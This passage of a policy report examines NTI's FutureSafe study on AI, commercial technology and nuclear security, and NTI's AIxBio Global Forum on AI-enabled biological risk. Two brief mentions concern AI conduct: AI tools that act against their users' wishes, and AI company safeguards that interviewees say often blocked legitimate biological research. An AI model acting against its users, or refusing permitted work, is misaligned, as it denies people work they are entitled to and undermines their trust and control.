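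NTI later brought the series under the FutureSafe name. In 2025 Kusnezov hosted Kimberly Budil, director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, for a one-hour conversation about biological and nuclear security and the difficulties of modernization. NTI says the series is meant to find new ideas, partnerships and "tangible actions", but its *FutureSafe Innovation Forum* lists only these two events and no resulting partnership. Budil was also among the experts interviewed for the study.

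### How the study worked

Douglas Shaw, a senior adviser to FutureSafe, and four co-authors interviewed 32 people. The interviewees included Jill Hruby, who had co-written the 2021 paper on AI in nuclear systems and then run the US nuclear weapons agency, and James Winnefeld, who had proposed the slower alternative to automated launch. The team also interviewed Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the physicist James Acton and the technology writer Cory Doctorow. The Hess Foundation, Steven and Alison Krausz, and Ray and Meredith Rothrock funded the work.

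Shaw and colleagues organized the interviews around six questions:

1. How might AI, combined with other emerging technologies, increase the risk of nuclear use?
2. What opportunities do these technologies offer for preventing it?
3. In what ways might the combination make nuclear use more or less likely?
4. How far are the main decision makers considering the effects on nuclear forces, doctrine and policy?
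5. Which aspects deserve more attention, in the United States and elsewhere?
6. Who should invest in what, and who should develop which rules, to reduce the danger?

Shaw and colleagues use "nuclear security" to mean everything that prevents nuclear war and controls nuclear technology, though the term often means just protecting nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. They asked how an adversary might use commercial technology against the people and machines that make up an arsenal, and set aside the familiar question of whether AI might come to control nuclear weapons.

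### Five trends in commercial technology

The interviewees pointed to five trends besides the growth of commercial space flight:

- **Ubiquitous sensing.** Phones, satellites and networked devices record what people do and leave a trail of data. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it "digital exhaust".
- **Large language models as "informational planets".** The phrase comes from a book by Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato and refers to the range of what these models contain. AI can also find patterns in the routines of a person or a whole organization.
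- **Mass microtargeting.** Advertisers tailor messages to individuals, and AI can sort very large numbers of people into groups for the same purpose. Someone could use this to deceive or harass them.
- **Swarming devices and telepresence.** People can direct many drones or robots from far away, whether for farming, rescue work or attack.
- **Changes to human control.** AI tools invent facts and sometimes act against their users' wishes. People who rely on them may lose skills, or may not realize they are using AI.

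Any of these could affect nuclear forces even if no military put AI into its command system. For example, an officer might follow every rule at work but rely on a compromised AI assistant at home.

### Three risks

The first group of risks concerns new weaknesses in nuclear forces. Deterrence requires forces that could survive an attack and strike back, and secrecy has long helped protect them. American planners drawing up a nuclear war plan in 1960 needed painstaking intelligence work to estimate where Soviet weapons were. Today companies sell detailed satellite images, and phones record much of what happens around them.

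Interviewees also worried about the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. An adversary could spread false reports or make the president doubt that the forces were ready or loyal. Several feared "good decisions based on bad information". One noted that a president under extreme time pressure would choose among prepared options, which an adversary might be able to predict. Another thought a briefing written by a language model could look so polished that the president would assume people had already checked it.

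The next risk was that a war might become nuclear in new ways. Part of the concern was the growing military use of commercial satellites, which cheaper launches have made possible. In constant dollars, $1 million was enough to put about 15 kilograms into low orbit on the Space Shuttle in 1981 and about 667 kilograms on a Falcon Heavy in 2018. SpaceX alone now has more than 8,000 satellites in orbit, whereas governments operated fewer than 500 in the 1990s. One interviewee thought Russia lacked the skilled people to compete in new technology over the long run. Shaw and colleagues inferred that Russia might plan to use nuclear weapons to offset American advantages.

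Interviewees also worried that conventional weapons could increasingly destroy nuclear ones. A government that feared losing its missiles this way might feel pressure to use them early, and it might not be able to tell whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. On June 1, 2025, after the interviews had ended, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones launched from nearby trucks and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. The attack is the study's best evidence that nuclear forces have become more exposed, but it is weaker evidence about escalation because Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

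The last risk was that more states, or even terrorists, might obtain nuclear weapons. The hardest part of building one is getting the fissile material, and several interviewees feared that AI and advanced manufacturing would make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. A weapons program needs far less enrichment capacity than a power reactor, so its plant can be smaller and easier to hide. But the interviewees also stressed that creating and maintaining a nuclear arsenal remains difficult. The study cites no case in which AI has helped anyone enrich uranium.

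### From phone data to pressure on nuclear crews

Shaw and colleagues call the people in a nuclear arsenal its "human layer". Their most distinctive argument is that commercial data could help an adversary weaken these people without attacking any weapon. The argument has five steps, and the later ones have less support.

| Step in the argument | Support in the study |
|---|---|
| Commercial services collect data about nuclear personnel, and outsiders can buy or steal some of it. | A general account of phones, apps and data brokers, with no documented case involving nuclear personnel |
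| Software can use such data to learn what a person is like. | A 2015 paper on judgments of personality |
| An adversary can reach many chosen people at once. | A press report on the reach of troll farms before the 2020 US election |
| Sustained pressure would make nuclear personnel less effective. | Expert opinion |
| The loss would be large enough to weaken deterrence. | Expert opinion, including one interviewee's estimate |

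The 2015 paper found that a computer could judge people's personalities better than other people could. Shaw and colleagues describe this as predicting behavior better than a spouse can, which is a stronger claim. An adversary can't predict how an officer will act in a crisis just from knowing that the officer is anxious or outgoing. Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook, but that figure doesn't measure how many people they influenced.

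There is better evidence that phone data can expose soldiers to physical attack. On New Year's Day 2023, a Ukrainian missile killed 89 Russian soldiers in occupied Donetsk, and the Russian government said their phones had given away their position. But this was a conventional strike near a front line, and a missile crew in Montana faces a different danger.

One interviewee described a "digital decimation", an attack prepared over years that could reduce a country's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more. Nobody has tested that figure. A country with hundreds of missiles would still have most of them after such an attack, so the loss alone would not make a first strike attractive. The danger would be greater if the people affected had rare skills, or if the attack left a president unsure that the rest of the force would respond.

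The argument is still a good reason to look for the missing evidence. Militaries screen nuclear personnel for debt, disloyalty and other weaknesses, largely on the assumption that no adversary is creating them. Without a new treaty or weapon, a military could check what data brokers hold on its own crews and run exercises to test how well they cope with harassment or false messages.

### Three opportunities

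Like Hruby and Miller, interviewees thought AI could improve warning of an attack. One urged great care with the simulated data needed to train such systems. Shaw and colleagues also describe a "multi-model rule", under which several different AI models would vote on whether a warning was real.

Voting could greatly reduce false alarms in the invented early-warning system described earlier. Suppose three models each wrongly flag 1 harmless event in 1,000, make their mistakes independently, and trigger an alarm only if at least two agree. The chance of a false alarm on any one event is then 3f²(1 − f) + f³, where f is each model's error rate, or about 3 in a million. Over a million harmless events, false alarms would fall from 1,000 to about 3, and roughly one alarm in four would be real.

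Most of this gain, like the benefit of the radar check, would disappear if the models made the same mistakes. Engineers would have to build and train the models differently from one another, which would be hard because all of them must rely on simulation.

The next opportunity was to make deterrence harder to disrupt. Shaw and colleagues suggested replacing a few large military satellites with many small ones, and using cryptographic records to show which data went into an AI model. Shirley Ann Jackson, a former university president, proposed a "digital immune system" that would include decoy online profiles of people such as missile officers, to give warning if someone began to target that group. Several interviewees wanted AI laboratories and companies with large stores of data to take part in frequent war games.

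Another interviewee imagined a fully digitized US weapons complex that could design and produce weapons quickly enough to bring rivals to the negotiating table. This is hard to reconcile with a different interviewee's remark that stability depends on convincing adversaries of "the things we are not going to do", because a rival could easily see faster production as preparation for an arms race.

The third opportunity lies in arms control and in finding secret weapons programs. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A state might use wireless tags and such proofs to show that its warheads were inside a declared area without saying exactly where. This is still only an idea, but the study also includes two examples of work already done:

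- In 2019 and 2020 NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group, used machine learning to search trade data for signs of nuclear smuggling. They found twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work had. In a set of more than 4 million records, the software helped to find 50 new leads, though a lead is not proof of smuggling.
- Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues found what appeared to be North Korea's main assembly plant for missile launchers. They started with a 2013 propaganda video, modeled the building with free software, and matched its unusual windows to satellite images.

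Lewis's work also shows why some of these opportunities are hard to separate from the risks. Methods that expose a North Korean factory could help expose any country's mobile missile launchers. More openness helps inspectors but also makes a first strike easier to plan. Shaw and colleagues describe both effects but do not work out when one would outweigh the other.

### Weighing the interviews

The interviewees had experience that few other groups could match, but NTI chose them, and some had close ties to it. Six of the 32 are on its board: Des Browne, Jackson, Moniz, Mullen, Ray Rothrock and Nathalie Tocci. Rothrock also helped to pay for the study. Kusnezov was both an interviewee and the program's head. Shaw and colleagues thank the board and the advisory group for engaging with the work in progress several times. These ties don't make the answers wrong, but they make agreement among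 the interviewees weaker evidence than agreement among people without such ties.

The list of interviewees has a more serious gap. It includes investors, scientists and former officials, but nobody whose listed employer builds leading AI models or sells personal data. People at such companies could have said how much data a foreign government could buy, or which safeguards the companies already had. Several of the ideas about commercial AI come instead from books by technology executives.

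Shaw and colleagues say the study does not reflect any one interviewee's views. They didn't seek a consensus, which let them include unusual ideas such as Jackson's decoys. But they attribute most opinions to unnamed people, using words like "several" or "multiple", so readers can't tell whether four or twenty agreed, or whether anyone objected. They also give no probabilities. Hruby and Miller at least ranked the uses of AI by risk and benefit, but the 2025 study gives policymakers little help in deciding which danger to deal with first.

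Studying technologies together has an advantage, because the argument about nuclear crews depends on the combination of phones, data brokers, AI and social media, and a study of AI alone would probably have missed it. The drawback is that the remedy depends on which technology causes the problem. Much of the danger in space comes from cheap rockets and would exist without AI, while protecting crews may depend more on privacy law than on anything AI developers do.

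The interviews also don't fully support the study's broadest conclusion, that the United States should emphasize innovation over replacing Cold War systems in its $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion modernization program. They show that new technology creates dangers for an old design, but not that a more innovative design would be safer. NTI's *AI & Tech* notes that 41 of the 46 weapons and related systems examined in the US modernization plan will receive new or upgraded digital components, "with implications for cybersecurity". Some of the danger therefore comes from modernizing, and adopting commercial technology faster could add to it.

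### The recommendations to Congress

The study's first recommendation was that Congress establish a National Security Commission on Nuclear Security Innovation, with its own staff and funding. Its members would come from nuclear security and several branches of technology. They would advise on research, diplomacy and partnerships with companies, and look specifically at weaknesses in networks and the human layer. They would also draw on the classified fail-safe review the Pentagon had completed.

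The model was the AI commission that Schmidt chaired with Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In March 2021 it recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize nuclear use. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had not mentioned AI. In the 2022 review, the government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Shaw and colleagues credit the commission with the change. The commission may well have helped, although officials could have had other reasons for the new wording.

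A commission could address some of the interview study's weaknesses. With access to classified information, its members could find out whether adversaries are already collecting data on nuclear personnel, and they could question companies as well as experts. The 2022 wording already covers the information that reaches a president, so they could also ask whether the government is keeping its promise.

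The second recommendation was for Congress to give companies more reason to work on nuclear security. Shaw and colleagues proposed three bodies, each based on an existing military office. One would bring commercial technology into the nuclear complex, another would speed up the delivery of new tools, and "NucWERX" would pair innovative companies with the national laboratories. Congress could also create new laboratories. They do not estimate the cost of these proposals, and they say little about how the government would keep companies' faster pace from weakening the slow testing that nuclear systems need.

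### After the study

In November 2025 Shaw and colleagues wrote that NTI could spend the next year testing the findings with a new group of nuclear and technology experts, and then work with governments on a worldwide effort to develop technology for preventing nuclear war. In August 2026 NTI's *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security* still described the group as anticipated. NTI has published nothing to show that the group has met, though the proposed year was not yet over. NTI has also not reported any action by Congress on either recommendation.

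In December 2025, shortly after the study came out, Kusnezov described FutureSafe in a podcast interview as a way to use new technologies to detect the risks they create, according to NatSec Tech's summary, *Dimitri Kusnezov on the Opportunities at the Intersection of AI* (2025). By July 2026 NTI listed him as former staff. NTI's *Dimitri Kusnezov* gives no date or reason for his departure and names no successor.

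NTI kept the FutureSafe name after his tenure, and in August 2026 it was still describing a "FutureSafe early warning system" that would follow new technology and identify risks before they became crises. It also said it was using AI agents to measure nuclear and biological risk in real time. NTI has not published results from either project or named a new head of FutureSafe, and its July 2026 impact report mentions the program only in the spending table.

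## The AIxBio Global Forum: how it was set up and how it works

NTI | bio began its work on AI and biology before FutureSafe existed. It now does much of that work through the AIxBio Global Forum, an international group of experts who discuss how AI might help someone cause biological harm and what companies, scientists and governments could do about it. Joining is voluntary, and the Forum has no legal powers.

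### The 2023 report

*The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), NTI | bio's first report on the subject, proposed the Forum. Sarah Carter was a policy consultant, Nicole Wheeler ran a research group at the University of Birmingham, and their three co-authors worked for NTI. They interviewed more than 30 specialists in AI, biotechnology, biosecurity and governance. NTI launched the report alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. NTI's *Report Launch* lists speakers from Google DeepMind and from Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order.

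Besides language models and biological design tools, Carter and colleagues looked at automated science, in which AI takes over steps of research such as forming a hypothesis or running an experiment with laboratory robots. The interviewees disagreed about how great the danger was and which tools posed most of it, though they broadly agreed that AI would let more people engineer living things. Carter and colleagues also stressed that a beginner with a language model would still need money, materials, a laboratory and skills learned only through practice, and that turning a design tool's output into a working organism remained hard.

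The first of their six recommendations was to create an international "AI-Bio Forum". AI developers from companies and universities would meet regularly with biosecurity experts from government and civil society. They would share methods for safeguarding AI models, watch for new risks and agree on how to handle confidential or dangerous information. The other recommendations covered faster-moving national regulation, wider use of existing safeguards, research into new ones, stricter checks on orders for DNA, and AI tools to prepare for pandemics.

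The interviewees disagreed about what kind of international body to create. A few wanted a formal agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Others thought AI was changing too fast and affected too many industries for central oversight to work. Carter and colleagues chose the less formal option and stated that the recommendations were theirs alone.

They also described a problem any such group would face. Only a few companies can build the largest language models, but small university teams produce many of the biological design tools and usually publish them for anyone to use. These teams have less money for safeguards and may see them as a burden. To influence design tools, the Forum would therefore have to reach academic scientists as well as AI companies.

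It would also need a wider range of countries. Many interviewees wanted Africa and Asia involved, but the 27 people named in the report worked almost entirely for American and European institutions.

### From proposal to first meeting

On January 11, 2024, NTI | bio brought together specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and international security to plan the group. NTI argued that no international body could yet coordinate work on these risks. The group held its first meeting online on April 10 and 11, with more than 25 participants. According to NTI, they included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States, and representatives of multilateral institutions. One participant said that a country must invest to benefit from AI, "but the risks will come for free." Participants wanted countries without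 advanced AI to take part too.

NTI | bio revised the group's aims after the April meeting, using feedback from the participants. In January it had wanted the group to produce best practices for testing and safeguarding AI models and to work toward global norms. The new plan was for a research agenda that would help others develop such practices, and for the group to promote national and global governance. The Forum would do less of the technical work itself and press more directly for rules. The three objectives on NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, the group's main page, are close to the April version:

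- Develop a shared understanding of the biosecurity risks associated with AI.
- Support the development and spread of tools and practices that protect beneficial uses of AI in biology while guarding against the risks.
- Promote the adoption of national and global governance.

NTI first called the group the International AI-Bio Forum. In June 2024, after a BIRRI meeting in Cambridge, England, NTI called it the AI-Bio Global Forum, and by July it had settled on AIxBio Global Forum. NTI gave no reason for the change, and the group did not become a separate organization when it was renamed.

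### Choosing a structure

NTI brought a white paper on the group's structure to the Cambridge meeting. *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) compares seven organizations, including the World Economic Forum, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS, which NTI incubated, promotes the screening of DNA orders.

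For the short term, NTI chose IBBIS and the World Economic Forum as its models. Both are independent and work with governments as well as companies, and IBBIS also has a group of technical experts who work on specific projects. NTI acknowledged that IBBIS might have limited reach without official ties to the United Nations, and that the World Economic Forum does not set standards or develop tools.

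For the longer term, NTI considered three options.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Join a UN agency or similar standard-setting body, on the pattern of ICAO | Credibility with governments, since 193 countries belong to ICAO | ICAO standards take about two years on average, and governments would have to agree to create the new body |
| Remain an independent international organization | Speed and a clear focus on AI and biology | Possibly little influence on global norms |
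| Join an AI group such as the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with company members | An existing network of companies and experts | No explicit focus on biosecurity, and possibly too little standing with many governments |

NTI doubted that governments would agree on a new UN body in the current political climate, so it leaned toward making the Forum independent. The Forum could then start with a few willing countries and add others over time.

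### How a draft becomes a Forum statement

The Forum's technical work starts in working groups. The white paper proposed two, which still exist, one on biological design tools and the other on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. They first met online on September 25 and October 17, 2024. Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI, reported that more than 50 experts took part across the two sessions. That is about twice the size NTI gives for the Forum itself, so some of them probably came from outside it.

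NTI's descriptions suggest the following route for a new idea:

1. NTI | bio and the Forum's members choose a subject that fits the Forum's research agenda.
2. A working group discusses the subject and makes recommendations. At the first meeting on design tools, for example, participants discussed recording metadata about how a user had made a design, which could help a DNA supplier judge an order.
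3. The working group shares its results with the full Forum, whose members come from countries with very different levels of AI development.
4. The Forum publishes an analysis, a statement or recommendations.
5. NTI | bio and individual members present the results to governments, companies and funders.

NTI says this arrangement gives the Forum's statements "the full weight of international consideration". NTI does not explain how the Forum approves a text, such as whether a majority is enough or whether members can record a dissent. This matters less when experts sign a statement by name, but readers of an unsigned analysis cannot tell how many members support it.

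It is not always clear whether advice comes from the Forum or from NTI. NTI's list of Forum activity includes the recommendations that NTI | bio sent the US government in 2025 for its AI Action Plan. But NTI | bio gave that advice in its own name, and an official who read it would not have known whether the Forum's international experts agreed.

The members also have to be careful about what they tell each other. A list of dangerous AI outputs, or a detailed account of how a safeguard works, could be an information hazard, meaning that it could help the people the Forum wants to stop. Companies may also regard their safeguards as trade secrets. The white paper left both problems for the Forum's early meetings to resolve.

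### Who belongs

The Forum has more than 25 members, and NTI names the 19 who wanted to make their participation public.

| Type of body | Named members |
|---|---|
| AI developer | Conor Griffin (Google DeepMind) |
| DNA synthesis company | James Diggans (Twist Bioscience) |
| Funders and research agencies | Claire Qureshi (Sentinel Bio), Andrew Hebbeler (Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, or CEPI), Nicole Wheeler (Advanced Research + Invention Agency, Britain) |
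| Universities | Ayelet Berman (National University of Singapore), Lobna Ben Khelifa (Applied Science University, Jordan), Suryesh Namdeo (Indian Institute of Science), Oyewale Tomori (Redeemer's University, Nigeria), Weiwen Zhang (Tianjin University, China) |
| Policy and biosecurity groups | Ayodotun Bobadoye (Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium), Maria Espona (ArgIQ), Piers Millett (IBBIS), Sella Nevo (RAND), Ravi Panwar (United Services Institution of India), Brian Tse (Concordia AI, China), Zakariyau Yusuf (Tech Governance Project) |
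| No affiliation given | Ryan Ritterson, Lama Saouma |

At least eight of the 19 members work for institutions in Africa, Asia or the Middle East, a much wider geographic spread than among the people interviewed in 2023. The two members from Chinese institutions are especially useful to a group that wants worldwide practices, because China is a leader in both AI and biotechnology.

The public list has no government ministry, regulator or UN agency. The nearest thing to a government body is Wheeler's employer, a research funder that the British government set up. Google DeepMind is the only major AI developer on the list, which omits OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies that build AI models. Concordia AI is listed, but it works on AI safety and does not build models. The list also leaves out the best-known academic makers of biological design tools, such as the Institute for Protein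 Design at the University of Washington, whose executive director was interviewed for the 2023 report.

Anthropic and several multilateral institutions also had people at the first meeting. Some of the organizations at that meeting may be among the Forum's unnamed members, who number at least seven. Government officials in particular may prefer not to be listed. But outsiders cannot check who the unnamed members are, and an AI company that takes part privately is under less pressure to follow the Forum's advice.

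Many of the named members already had ties to NTI. Wheeler co-wrote the 2023 report, and Diggans, Nevo and Ritterson gave interviews for it. Millett runs the organization that NTI incubated. In 2024, CEPI and Sentinel Bio joined NTI as founding signatories of an agreement on research funding. NTI has also reported that Emily Leproust, the chief executive of Twist, was elected to its board.

These connections help explain how NTI could fill an international group within months of proposing it. They also mean that some of the agreement inside the Forum is among people who had already worked together. The members from India, Jordan and Nigeria are useful because they are less likely to share the assumptions behind the 2023 report.

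### The 2025 statement

In July 2025 the Forum published its main public text to date. The signatories of the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) made three main claims about AI:

- It could make it easier for malicious people to cause harm, by giving them knowledge and helping them fix mistakes as they design and build a biological agent.
- It could increase the harm they are able to cause, by helping them design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. The signatories thought this might be feasible within a few years without adequate safeguards, although they were unsure of the timing.
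- It could weaken existing defenses. A new design might escape the systems that detect outbreaks, resist medical treatment or pass the checks on DNA orders.

They also warned about AI agents that carried out many research steps on their own and were beginning to work with laboratory equipment. The worst case they described was a sophisticated group releasing an engineered pathogen that did as much damage as COVID-19, or much more.

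The text has no references and gives no probability for any of these events, so it is evidence of what the signatories believed, and its weight depends on who they are. They include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. NTI announced "more than 35" expert signatories. The July version listed 40 names, and the version now on NTI's website, *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, lists 43. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is one of the three added later.

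Thirteen of the Forum's 19 named members signed. The other six, who include Griffin of Google DeepMind and Nevo of RAND, may have joined the Forum later or needed an employer's permission, so their absence does not prove they disagreed. The signatories listed their affiliations only to identify themselves, so their signatures do not commit their employers.

The statement ends with a single request to governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society. The signatories ask them all to work together on governance and technical safeguards while supporting the beneficial uses of AI. The more specific requests are in NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, and they are NTI's own recommendations:

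- **Governments** should invest in safeguards for biological AI tools. Once best practices exist, they should promote them through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives.
- **Funders** should also invest in safeguards, and should consider biosafety and biosecurity when they decide which research to support. NTI points them to the Bio Funders Compact, the 2024 agreement that CEPI and Sentinel Bio signed.
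- **Companies and scientists** get no separate request. They would feel the effects through the conditions that governments and funders set.

This gap is surprising for a group that includes a leading AI company and a DNA supplier. Protein designers had already promised more in an open letter, whose 131 signatories, The Decoder reported, pledged to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and to keep evaluating their software for risks. An outsider could later check whether a laboratory had kept that promise, but the Forum's statement includes no promise that can be checked in a comparable way.

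### What happened to the report and the statement

NTI | bio presented the statement to governments in Geneva at a side event during a 2025 BWC working group meeting. NTI's *A Call to Action* lists Bobadoye, Teran and Tse as the speakers. Hearing from African and Chinese experts as well as an American nonprofit may have made it harder for diplomats to dismiss the message as a Western concern. But side events are outside the formal negotiations, and states do not have to respond to them.

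The 2023 report had already reached some officials. The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership that includes many governments, cites it in its *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), though a citation is weak evidence that any government changed its policy because of the report.

In February 2026 NTI also issued a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), separately from the Forum. The joint statement presented biosecurity as a strategic priority and recommended exchanges and joint training (NTI and CACDA, 2026). NTI described it as a call for stronger oversight and responsible practice where AI and biotechnology overlap. It is some evidence that Chinese experts are interested in the subject, but it doesn't show that the Forum's statement persuaded them.

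The Forum's activity page lists no law, regulation or company policy that followed from the 2025 statement. Little more than a year has passed, and governments often take longer to write rules. A better early test would be whether funders have added biosecurity conditions to their grants, which they can do without legislation.

### What a voluntary group can and cannot do

The Forum can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, including experts from countries whose governments distrust each other. It can identify a danger early, agree on terms and draft practices for others to adopt, but it cannot make a company test a model, delay a release or hand over data.

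NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets out the rules of the Forum's newest working group. Participants join by invitation and may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. The group does not publish its membership. It will not certify evaluations, audit companies' safety frameworks or decide for them whether to release a model. These restrictions make it easier for competitors and citizens of rival countries to take part, but they also prevent the group from discovering anything a company wants to hide.

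Like the Forum, most official bodies in this field cannot give orders. In November 2024, seven months after the Forum's first meeting, governments set up what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the network's members as the European Union, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The network has since met in Seoul and written a guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The network has government staff and official standing, which the Forum lacks, but it has no Chinese member.

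The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works through guidelines and voluntary standards, according to its parent agency, NIST. Separately, NIST is restarting a task group on measuring AI capabilities relevant to chemical and biological security. The task group's subject overlaps with the Forum's, so the two could duplicate each other's work. They could also help each other if American officials adopted methods that experts in China and Europe had already discussed.

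ICAO comes closest to a body that can bind its members. Governments created it by treaty, and it sets standards and carries out audits. A country that departs from a standard must notify the organization, so other members at least know. No such body exists for AI. Creating one would require an agreement that NTI considers unlikely, and slow procedures would be a serious problem when companies release new models every few months.

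National governments can act sooner, since they can regulate the companies and laboratories within their borders. Voluntary practices can lead to such rules, but the history of DNA screening suggests that this may take a long time. The US government recommended in 2010 that DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. Carter and colleagues found that many suppliers were doing so by 2023, but the practice was uneven and no country required it, so less careful companies could ignore the guidance.

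That is a bigger problem for biosecurity than for many other fields, because a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier. Similarly, if nine AI developers restrict a dangerous capability and a tenth publishes a model without safeguards, much of the benefit of the nine restrictions is lost. The Forum's advice will probably have the most effect where someone else can enforce it. A funder can write it into a grant, a DNA supplier can refuse an order, and a government can turn it into law.

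### Money and independence

NTI has published no budget for the Forum, and the group's main page names no funder. The 2023 report thanks Fidelity Charitable, which manages charitable accounts for many donors, so the original source of the money is unknown. In the white paper, NTI suggested that philanthropies or governments might pay for the Forum, with precautions against undue influence by any one organization or government. It also recommended openness about finances, as at IBBIS.

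OpenAI has funded related work by NTI. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reports that NTI was one of 14 organizations that shared $1 million in grants. Each could also receive up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. Hayley Severance, a deputy vice president of NTI | bio, said NTI's project would look at what stops laboratories and countries from sharing information about AI's biological risks.

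The project addresses a problem that the Forum's members also face, but the article does not link the grant to the Forum. If the money did support the Forum, the Forum would have funding from a company whose products its members discuss. A published list of funders would let readers judge that.

In 2024 NTI hoped the Forum would become an independent organization with its own staff between mid-2026 and mid-2027. In August 2026 it was still an NTI project, and NTI and Concordia AI were using it to launch the evaluation group.

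## What the Forum produces: horizon scans, safeguards for biological tools and evaluation practice

Before NTI announced the evaluation group, the Forum's public output consisted mainly of the 2025 statement and two horizon scans, while NTI | bio designed safeguards for biological tools under its own name. All of this work is based on the assumption that AI makes it easier to cause biological harm. The largest experiment to test this found only modest support for it, though the models tested are now more than a year old.

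### How NTI compiles the scans

NTI | bio plans to publish a scan every six months for officials, biosecurity researchers and technology developers. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, the authors use published research, preprints, model evaluations and company disclosures, and consult roughly 10 to 20 experts from universities, companies and policy groups. They invite both earlier participants and new ones. The Forum's horizon-scanning working group then comments on the draft and looks for gaps.

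This method is fast, which matters when many results first appear in a preprint or a product launch. But a scan is a summary of informed opinion. The scans don't name the experts or give probabilities, and NTI doesn't explain how conflicting views are weighed. The phrase "some experts noted" could mean two people or ten.

### The first scan, March 2026

Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* drew on consultations with 21 experts in late 2025. Protein design was advancing quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 could model how proteins fit with each other and with other molecules. Six months after its release, other developers published Boltz-1, an open-source competitor with comparable abilities that had needed a quarter of the computing power. A company that restricts such a tool may therefore gain only a few months before others can download something similar.

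The experts disagreed about models that learn from DNA, which some thought revolutionary and others found underwhelming. The best known was the Arc Institute's Evo. Its developers gave it extra training and used it to generate 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which worked. The experts also disagreed about whether progress depended more on better algorithms or better data. Teran treated data as a serious bottleneck, especially for the rare cases that matter most for both discoveries and misuse.

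Teran thought the most important trend might be AI agents that can run biological software. Teran expected that over the next 6 to 18 months they would improve most at processing biological data and less at designing new proteins or organisms. The first scan covered commercial investment more briefly, naming the leading companies and noting that private money, combined with cuts in US government research funding, might move the center of the field from universities to industry.

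### What changed by spring

When NTI announced the first scan, it said AIxBio tools were advancing faster than many experts had predicted. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), the spring edition, came out about two months later and began with "steady, incremental progress". Part of the difference may be tone, since the interviews for the two scans were only months apart.

The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design had released RFdiffusion3, an open-source tool that handled jobs previously split among separate models and ran about ten times faster than its predecessor. The experts considered it a refinement. Large general-purpose biological models still did poorly on cases unlike their training data, and specialized tools beat them on particular tasks.

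Coding agents had changed more. With products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a researcher could describe an analysis in ordinary language and have an agent write, run and correct the code. Biological software was easier to use with these general products than with the specialized scientific agents of mid-2025. Some experts saw a pause in efforts to connect language models directly to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. Interviewees also said the companies' safeguards often blocked legitimate work.

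Commercial investment got much more attention in the spring. Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio, a drug discovery startup, and OpenAI had partnerships with two biotechnology companies. In its partnership with Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. The experts pointed out that such laboratories could repeat specific procedures but could not do the range of work a person does.

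The data bottleneck had also changed, because the best data were increasingly private. Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company, attributed large gains to unreleased data and methods. Secrecy may keep some tools from malicious users, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the tools can do.

NTI considered the most important policy development to be a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, which would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify their customers. Analysts warned that the bill relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, while AI tools may eventually design harmful sequences that don't match any known ones.

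The interviews for the spring scan ended on April 1. Within about three weeks, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and NTI added a closing section on "step-changes" in language models. NTI estimated that OpenAI releases a model roughly every six weeks, so about four could appear between scans. The companies' own documents are therefore a better source of current information about language models, while the scans are more useful on topics that change more slowly, such as data, laboratory automation and legislation.

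The forecasts are hard to check. The first scan predicted that "closed-loop discovery systems", which would design, test and refine proteins without human involvement, were 6 to 18 months away. In the spring, NTI left them off its near-term list and placed related systems, which would also retrain their own models, two to five years away. In a post about the spring scan, Teran still expected closed-loop systems in the coming months. These forecasts may be compatible because the systems differ, but NTI never compared the old forecasts with the new ones and wrote only that events were continuing largely as expected.

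### Where the "under 3 percent" figure comes from

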